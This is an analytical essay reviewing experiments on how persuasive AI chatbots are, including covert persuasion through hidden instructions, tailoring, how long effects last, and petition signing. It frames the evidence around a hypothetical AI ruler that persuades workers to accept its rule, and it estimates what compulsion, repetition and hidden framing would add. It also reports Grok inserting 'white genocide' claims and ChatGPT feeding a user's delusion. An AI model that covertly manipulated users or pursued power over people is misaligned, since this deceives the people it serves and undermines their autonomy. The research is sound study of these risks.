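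The same researchers also tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few people had strong party loyalties. Support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Opinions about an AI government would probably be more like opinions about Trump than about the ballot measure, because people living under it would have heard a great deal about it and had to take some attitude toward it every day. If so, the American presidential result is a better guide to how far one conversation would move them than the 13-point average for British policies.

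Lin and colleagues also found that the AIs persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use any. As AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* points out, campaigns usually try to arouse fear, anger or hope, but the chatbots did best with calm discussion that acknowledged people's concerns.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They mainly measured the share of people who took the AI's side at all, so their figures are not comparable with points on an agreement scale. Talking with an AI raised support for the tuition policy by about 20 percentage points, while watching an ad raised it by 13.5.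 The AI was more persuasive partly because people spent more time with it, since the ad lasted a minute at most and the AIs typically wrote more than 600 words.

The second experiment compared four models from late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted about 19% of people, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 3 15% and Grok 4 12%. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok roughly last in the first experiment, which used older models. Instructions mattered even more for GPT-5, which shifted 20% of people when simply told to persuade but only 11% when told to use information, the instruction that had worked so well in Britain. That same instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive.

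Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how far people's views moved, which complicates the case for information. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and rebutting the person's position was associated with less movement. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An AI may suggest signing a petition once someone agrees, and keep rebutting someone who doesn't.

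The experiment that slowed the AI is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the speed limit at random. It shows that being able to say a lot quickly adds about 4 points. It doesn't show that telling any model to recite facts will help, since a model may already use as many as are useful. If newer GPT models resemble GPT-5 in this respect, the 2026 British experiments may even have understated how persuasive they are, because every model in the attitude experiments was told to use information.

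### What an AI gains from knowing its listener

None of these results depended on the AI having information about the person it was talking to. Yet people who hope or fear that AI could do better than one sermon for everyone have mostly had tailoring in mind. An AI might do two things that Jones could not. It might fit its message to a profile, meaning facts it has about someone before the conversation starts, and it might respond to what the person says during the conversation.

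Suppose an AI is trying to persuade Ben, the electrician who thinks it is a usurper, to accept its rule. If it has read his file and opens by talking about his daughter's school, it is tailoring to a profile. If Ben types that his rations have shrunk and it explains why, it is answering his objection, which it could do without a file. Chen and colleagues likewise rated two strategies separately, asking about a person's situation and responding to the person's earlier claims.

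The *Science* study has the most precise estimate of what a profile adds. In some conversations, the AI knew in advance how strongly the person agreed with the policy and had read their reasons. In others, the researchers had trained the AI, or a second AI that chose among its drafts, on this information and nine other facts such as age, gender and party. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than 1 point. The AIs without a profile could still read and answer whatever people typed, so the 0.43 points measure what the profile adds to ordinary conversation and are little evidence of how much answering objections helps.

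The main evidence on the other side comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, who had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters, human and AI, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the pairs in which one did better than the other. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported this as the AI being 64.4% more persuasive, which is a different claim. A rate of 64.4% means that the AI won about 1.8 times as often as it lost:

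64.4 ÷ 35.6 ≈ 1.8.

The researchers give the same result as an 81% increase in the odds, with a margin of error running from 26% to 161%.

Without the personal facts, GPT-4 still did somewhat better than humans in the first version of *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. Its lead with the facts was clear, but that does not establish that tailoring made the difference, although many readers concluded that it had. Establishing that would require comparing GPT-4 with the facts directly against GPT-4 without them, and with 900 people spread over several kinds of debate, the comparison would be imprecise. The results are compatible with a large benefit from tailoring, but also with one as small as the *Science* study found.

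Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, directly compared tailored messages with general ones. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a single general message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written for them using their answers from the start of the survey. Both kinds shifted people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so it rules out a big benefit from tailoring but not one of half a point.

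This result calls for caution. When the researchers summarized the central argument of each message, they found that the tailored and general messages made much the same arguments in different words. They intended this, so that they could measure the effect of tailoring alone, but a good human persuader who knew her audience would often change the argument itself.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting. It cites 2024 work by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's personalities were more persuasive than general ones. Part of the conflict comes from what researchers measured. Many of Matz's results concern how persuasive people thought a message was, and someone can admire an advertisement aimed at people like her without changing her mind. But some measure how much people would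 pay or donate, so this can't be the whole explanation. Tailoring may work better for a product, where people differ in what they want, than for a policy.

### Why tailoring might add so little

Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Imagine a workforce in which half the miners have children and half do not. An argument about schools moves the parents by 10 points and the others by 8, while an argument about wages moves the parents by 8 and the others by 10. An AI that gives everyone the same argument gets an average of 9 points:

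(10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9.

Giving each miner the better argument moves them by 10 points, so perfect knowledge of the audience gains 1 point over using a single argument for everyone. If the wrong argument moved people by 2 points instead of 8, a single argument would average 6 points, and the same knowledge would gain 4.

The measured gain from tailoring, less than half a point, suggests that people in these experiments responded similarly to the same arguments, or that the AI couldn't tell from a person's profile which arguments would persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues favor the first explanation, which fits earlier research in which new information changed the views of people of different parties and backgrounds by similar amounts.

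It is harder to say whether this would hold for a ruler's subjects. The volunteers in Britain disagreed about policies that had mostly not done them serious harm. The two men on Jones's plantation rounds, one whose wife lived in the next cabin and one whose wife was in Alabama, might have differed much more in how they responded to a sermon on running away. Tailoring might also keep people from walking out, as half of Jones's congregation did over a single topic. The experiments would mostly miss this benefit because they paid people to take part.

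A ruling AI would also have far more than nine facts about each person. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) summarizes a framework by Matz and Jacob Teeny that distinguishes ways of gathering personal information, types of information and strategies for using it. Experiments have tried only a few combinations of these. Most gave the AI people's answers to a short questionnaire, and people reveal little more while they talk. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the typical person typed 68 words in the whole conversation.

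In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations. A second group's AI received a description of the person, drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, life events and habits. The third group's AI started afresh each day.

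People rated the first two AIs as much more personal than the third, but felt no closer to them and did not find them more competent or useful. In all three groups these ratings rose from day to day. After the first conversation, people were less inclined to follow advice from the AIs that tailored it, perhaps because an AI that acts as if it knows someone can seem presumptuous. The AI with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instruction to be personal may itself have put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

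This evidence concerns advice and closeness, not political attitudes, and five days is short compared with the years a ruler would have. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rising ratings to repeated contact. That is plausible, but every group talked with an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contact from the effect of people getting used to the study. Still, if familiarity accounts for most of the effect, a ruler could achieve it by having the AI talk to everyone regularly, without keeping a file on anyone.

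People told the AI with a memory more about themselves as the days went on, and the increase was faster than in the other groups, although they did not report feeling more open. A ruler would want this kind of information, and tailoring may be more useful for finding out what workers think than for changing it.

People may believe an AI even if it knows little about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people made decisions in a fictional setting they knew nothing about. They were more likely to follow an AI assistant than an expert, even when the assistant did not tailor its advice to them. The experiment also varied how warm the assistant was and whether it used people's interests and background. Some of these variations changed what people thought, but those had no detectable effect on whose advice people relied on.

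### Conversation and sermon

If a profile adds little, the AI's advantage over a sermon has to come from conversation, but studies also disagree about whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a single message. In the *Science* study, conversation was clearly more persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points and 3.6 points more.

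The American experiment was large enough to detect a gap of 3 points, so its size doesn't explain the difference. Its conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the British study averaged nine. The British study also used newer models and told some of them to supply as much evidence as they could. Argyle and colleagues had tried to keep the arguments the same in every condition. If the advantage of a conversation comes from having room for more arguments, this would remove most of it.

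One of the American conditions, a "motivational interview", supports this interpretation. GPT-4 asked people about their own experiences and encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. This condition was the most responsive to the individual, because the AI offered no arguments of its own and worked only with what the person had told it. Yet it was often the least persuasive of the four, and it had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Attentive listening does not seem to persuade people by itself, at least when an AI does it by text.

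Answering objections could still matter when the answers contain something new. A worker who thinks the AI caused last week's power cut may ignore 30 facts about wages until somebody answers that charge. None of these studies measured this directly. Measuring it would require an AI that talked at length but ignored what people said, or a comparison between a conversation and a written text with the same length and number of claims. If the text did just as well, the AI's advantage over a sermon would be that people will read much more of an argument when it replies to something they wrote.

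## Whether persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

The experiments that found AI so persuasive paid people to discuss a chosen policy with it. People who open a chatbot on their own usually want help with something else, such as homework or a business plan, so a chatbot instructed to change their politics would have to work politics into those conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well an AI could change users' views this way without telling them.

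### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, voice conversations and a phone version. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Those who already had an AI assistant could bring over a summary of what it knew about them. Participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

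In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of these had a single conversation with an AI that openly challenged their view of basic income, as in a conventional persuasion experiment, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

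Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences about basic income as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and if no opening came up, it was to leave the subject alone.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views about it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. People also talk to chatbots about money and work fairly often. An AI company might have a reason to promote the policy, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a nonprofit that studies it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

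| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive effect (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Feeling that the AI was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

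The overt conversation had an effect equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to what earlier experiments would suggest. The average effects in the two large British studies of policy were about 10 points (2025) and 13 points (2026). Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by about 1 point on the same scale.

Even that small effect is hard to tell apart from zero. The margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the result is statistically significant by the usual test largely because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in only one direction. They also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the study, and found no detectable effect in any of them and no sign of one building over time.

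The AI could persuade people when they talked to it about basic income. Before the main experiment, the researchers had 1,000 other people talk to one of the chatbot's two models about either basic income or something unrelated. DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the chatbot's message about basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, which brought the share up to 60% by the end of the study. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with these changes, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the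 covert group's conversations.

Some of the 60% got a mention of basic income but no real argument. When the chatbot was supposed to argue against the policy, for example, it often conceded the benefits before expressing doubts. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anybody else, then its whole average effect must have come from those 51%:

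0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The researchers get 0.068 from unrounded figures. This is their estimate of how much the covert arguments moved the people who received them, and it is only twice the average for the whole group. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the effect, but one overt conversation had an effect more than ten times as large. The gap breaks down like this:

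- rarity: 0.068 ÷ 0.034 = 2
- weakness of the covert arguments: 0.36 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 5.3
- both together: 2 × 5.3 ≈ 10.6

So the chatbot's difficulty in finding an opening explains the smaller part of the gap, although it gets most of the attention in discussions of exposure. The factor of five is a rough estimate because the margin of error on 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136. The true factor could be less than three or far more than five.

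The covert arguments were weak partly because they were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. But length may not explain everything, because the people who encountered the subject at all did so in three or four conversations on average, so each read very roughly 200 words of these sentences over the eight weeks. The overt group read about that many in one sitting, although the overt AI could also make its case in sentences that didn't name basic income. People may not piece an argument together when they read it two sentences at a time, days apart.

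Some people had probably also forgotten what they read. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. In the 24 hours before the survey, about a quarter of those who took it had talked to the chatbot about money, which could prompt a covert argument. Among them, the covert arguments had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. Because these people chose to talk about money, they may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

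Repeated attempts don't seem to have persuaded people more. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third then had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against the idea that small nudges accumulate over the years, though a difference of about one conversation in eight weeks is a weak test of an AI that tries to persuade people every day.

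### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to feel that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations each. They trusted it as much as the comparison group did and sent it about as many messages, but all were paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. An ordinary customer with the same doubts could switch to another chatbot.

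A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and Velez and colleagues point out that either would make the effort easier to detect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A chatbot that does this doesn't have to wait for the rare conversation where the subject is relevant, but users can easily tell that it isn't giving ordinary help. Outsiders can also check for subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and seeing whether its answers change.

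People found the overt conversation much more biased and much more obviously persuasive than the covert chatbot, but it still moved them about ten times as far. Detection threatens a company mainly because users who feel pushed may not come back, though they can still be persuaded before they leave.

The researchers list reasons why their results could be too high or too low. The subject was one on which people's views are easy to shift, and they expect smaller shifts on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. Payments and suggested topics also gave the chatbot more chances to persuade people than it would normally get. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave it a mild instruction. A determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources, and its users would have used it for longer than four weeks. The participants also knew they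 were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

### How often people ask about politics

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade someone about politics when the user brings up the subject. Figures from the companies suggest that this is unusual. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the conversations, or about 25.

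The share of conversations about politics rises when people have a decision to make. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September figure. State primaries had a smaller effect. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, compares eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimates that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%.

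Most of these people wanted information, and only 3% of the political conversations in the Free Systems data ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, which get little news coverage and on which voters have the fewest fixed opinions. In earlier experiments, AI moved opinions on a ballot measure far more than opinions of American presidential candidates. People may therefore be asking chatbots for advice mostly on the questions where it is most likely to sway them. One reader of the Free Systems post argued that voters ask about things they aren't yet sure of, so an answer they seek out may influence them more than one a researcher shows them.

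A small percentage can also be a lot of people. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they use them to search for information. Free Systems notes that Facebook executives used to defend the company by saying politics made up only about 6% of what its users saw, but this didn't persuade many critics that Facebook had no effect on elections.

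A campaign has to pay to reach voters who don't start the conversation themselves. Zhongren Chen, who led the comparison of chatbots with campaign advertisements, also studied this cost with colleagues. Their *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates it at $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Simon gives the range in the published version as $48–$75. The cost per persuaded voter includes the cost of reaching people who aren't persuaded. For example, if it costs $5 to get someone into a conversation and one person in ten changes sides, each persuaded voter costs $50.

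Those estimates come from simulations, in which AI is cheaper by a quarter to a half, a useful but modest saving. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the expense is presumably getting people to talk. The same researchers found traditional methods much easier to expand, because a campaign can always buy more advertising but can't easily find more voters who will chat with its AI. They concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat of this kind to democracies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

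### Influence campaigns in the 2026 midterms

Foreign governments tried to use AI for propaganda in 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists state propaganda institutions among the users Anthropic caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the efforts reached people through news outlets that already had an audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

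The best-documented case from the midterms is a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group.

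Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts Talarico among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. He won despite the video, so it didn't decide the race, but he might have won by more without it. The video's effect is unknown because nobody randomly assigned Texans to see it.

Chatbots also helped spread the accusation. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim to people who asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Brandt attributes this to what researchers call a data void, a period in which a claim is so new that no reliable source has addressed it. Spreading a claim this way avoids the difficulty that the covert chatbot had with basic income, because the user has already raised the subject and wants an answer. It also works without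 the chatbot company's cooperation. But it reaches only people who ask, and probably only until somebody publishes a correction.

Rumors of election fraud also spread widely, though not necessarily with AI's help. The monitoring group Open Measures saw thousands of accounts promoting them on Election Day. Its report *After the Vote* says the rumors lost much of their force after Donald Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. They didn't regain a wide audience when he later shared posts casting doubt on the voting machines. One statement from a leader they trusted may have influenced people more than all the posts promoting the rumors, although his party's clear defeats probably also made the rumors harder to sustain.

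Some campaigns may have gone undetected. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October that American officials feared an AI-assisted effort against the vote but didn't know whether one was under way. Sources in DiMolfetta (2026), *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also described weakening cooperation between the federal government and the state and industry partners who would have helped look for one. Still, the outcome was similar in the 2024 election. A classified assessment found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns but found no evidence of successful interference, according to sources quoted in Matishak (2026), *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*.

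### Listeners who can't leave

A ruling AI would have far more chances to persuade people than a chatbot that has to wait for somebody to mention money. It would assign shifts and distribute rations, so it could use almost any question from a worker to remark on how well it governs. It could also make people listen. American employers facing a union drive have often required staff to attend meetings that argue against voting for the union, and slaveholders could order slaves to church.

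Results from the basic income experiment can be used to estimate roughly what compulsion might add. If the AI's passing remarks reached every worker, the effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.068 standard deviations, which is still tiny. If the AI made every worker sit through an open argument before each shift, the first conversation might move them by as much as 0.36 standard deviations, provided they responded as the volunteers did. Compulsion would therefore add more by keeping workers there for the whole argument than by reaching all of them.

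The AI could also choose the subject and hide that it was taking a side. Velez and colleagues tried something close to this in a preliminary trial, paying their users to discuss social media with the chatbot. A covert instruction to present social media as good for mental health moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced discussion, and part of the effect was still detectable weeks later. The 0.17 shift is about half the effect of the overt conversation on basic income, and five times that of the covert remarks. The two subjects may differ in other ways, but the trial suggests that covert persuasion can work reasonably well when somebody else arranges the conversation.

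An AI ruler would also have less to fear from annoying its audience. A company has to keep its arguments mild because its users can switch to a competitor, an option workers under an AI government wouldn't have. Independent auditors, who could expose a biased chatbot in a free country, would need the AI government's permission to publish.

Even so, workers might not pay attention. In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that awards points for reading about Xi Jinping's ideas and answering quizzes on them. Some workplaces required employees to report their scores, and programmers soon published software that earned the points automatically. A conversation is harder to fake, because the AI can ask what the worker thinks and detect an empty answer. But she can also tell from the question which answer is expected. Ben, the electrician who regards the AI as a usurper,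 could agree with everything it said for fifteen minutes each morning without changing his opinion.

Workers who did pay attention might still disagree. Velez and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in separating whether a message reaches people from whether they then agree with it. The people who hear the most about politics tend to be the hardest to persuade, because they already have opinions and know what to say in reply. An AI government would tell workers about itself every day, and they would see the results of its rule at home, so even the least political of them would soon have firm opinions about it.

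The volunteers who had the overt conversation, by contrast, had seldom thought about basic income, and the AI had nothing obvious to gain from changing their minds. They had agreed to take part and earned $10 for the final survey. They could have closed the window at any time, and the conversation lasted only a few minutes anyway. An experiment with these volunteers can't show how people respond when the speaker controls their food and won't let them leave. Half of Charles Colcock Jones's listeners walked out of his sermon on Onesimus because of what they had heard.

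## Whether persuasion lasts and changes what people do

A master needs years of work from people who are made worse off by it. A sincere opinion given to a researcher a few minutes after a conversation is weak evidence that persuasion could secure such work. The person may return to her old opinion within a month, or she may keep the new one and continue to work badly. Researchers have tested several times whether opinions last, but less often whether people act differently, and then only with acts that required very little sacrifice.

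### What is left months later

Most follow-ups measured people's views about a month after the conversation. In the *Science* study of British policies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues on the American presidential election, about a third remained, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. The AI had moved opposing voters by about 4 points at most, so little more than 1 point would have remained.

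Persuasion by an AI doesn't seem to fade any faster than persuasion by a person. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compared a pro-immigration chatbot with a video of a human advocate. Both still had a detectable effect five weeks later, and neither effect was larger.

The longest follow-up is of the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the volunteers, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

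The loss seems to slow over time. About 14% of the change was left, whereas losing 60% of the remainder every month would have left only 1% after five months and practically nothing after ten. This comparison is rough because the two British studies used different models and policies, but a small part of the change may be fairly permanent.

In an older experiment, persuasion faded much less. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence chosen to answer their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. In 2026 *Science* warned readers about errors in the study's data, which its editors are still evaluating. The three researchers say their corrected results match the originals, and the political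 scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments.

The AI in that study was arguing for the truth, which may be why the effect lasted. Someone who learns how a building could collapse without explosives can look the fact up again, whereas someone talked into supporting rent control will soon hear the case against it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and other colleagues, showed that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, but that a second conversation correcting the first reversed the effect.

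The most detailed record of how covert persuasion fades comes from the preliminary trial by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot was instructed to present social media as good for mental health. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. After nine weeks it was about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. One belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, people who had used the slanted chatbot were still less likely to say that scientists consider social media harmful. This could be chance, since the researchers asked five questions in seven surveys, but if beliefs about what experts think do fade most slowly, that would benefit a ruler who used covert persuasion.

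| Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 16%, indistinguishable from zero |
| American presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| British policies (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | no clear loss |
| British policies (2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |

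### Repeating the message

Fading would matter less to a ruler that could talk to everybody again next week. Suppose one conversation moves a worker by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives for a month. If she has one conversation a month, the total just after each one climbs toward

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If she has one a week, about 80% of the change survives until the next, and the total climbs toward

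10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 points.

That would turn most opponents into supporters. But the calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation adds as much as the first, and by then she would have heard all the arguments. The effects of the covert remarks about basic income didn't build up, but the remarks were too few and too short to show whether repeated persuasion adds up. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to study the effect of repeated conversations.

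*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI about the same subject, such as climate change. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Everyone talked with an AI, so the data can't show how their views would have developed without one. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, which suggests that many volunteers would not continue for a year.

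### Acts that cost a few minutes' pay

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AIs tried to get people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the group behind the petition.

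In the donation experiment, in which AI competed with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each person a real £1 bonus. After a conversation of about ten minutes, the person could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average gift by about 7p compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21p, more than three times as much.

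| Act | What the AI added | What the act cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 12.8 percentage points more signers in the first experiment, 19.7 in the second | A name, an email address and some unwanted emails |
| Giving part of a £0.50–£4 bonus to the group behind the petition | 8p | The money given |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for the group | 2.3 clicks | A few seconds |
| Leaving the money raised with the group instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 percentage points more people | Nothing |
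| Giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | 21p | The money given |

These volunteers earned about £12 an hour, so a £1 bonus was worth five minutes of their time, and the extra 21p about one minute. The bonus was also unexpected, and people can feel good about giving it to children in need. A miner who accepts a longer shift for the benefit of the machines that will replace him gives up much more and gets no such satisfaction. The experiments show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, which researchers previously had reason to doubt, but they provide very little evidence about sacrifices thousands of times larger.

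The effect on giving didn't last either. The researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

### Getting supporters to act

The arguments that change opinions may differ from those that get people to act. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for the AI. Telling it to supply facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 percentage points. Having people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the methods increased them by 23.7.

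Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how far each version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it added. This is weak evidence because they compared only eight versions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The finding about facts is firmer because, in both experiments, facts helped change opinions but gave no advantage in getting signatures.

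The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the additional signatures came from supporters who needed a push to sign. A similar conversation might persuade Ana, the electrician who accepts the AI's rule, to take an extra shift. Ben, the other electrician, might rate the AI somewhat higher afterward, but the experiments give little reason to expect him to work harder.

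This limits what a ruler could gain from persuasion, but it could still be useful. A government that already has some willing supporters could get more help from them, including reports on their neighbors. It would still need another way to deal with people like Ben.

### People who become devoted to a chatbot

Some people spend many hours talking with chatbots even though no campaign has recruited them. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman (2025) described one case in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked dozens of times whether this was real, and ChatGPT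 kept reassuring him. He sent warnings to government agencies at its urging. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

Other users have worked for the chatbot itself, or for a character it played. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Many had come to believe their chatbot had become conscious. They posted its manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared text meant to awaken the same character in other people's chatbots. Lopez relied on public posts, which can't show how much these people gave up.

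Attachment without delusion is more common. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users mourned it as a friend or partner, and their protests led the company to bring it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

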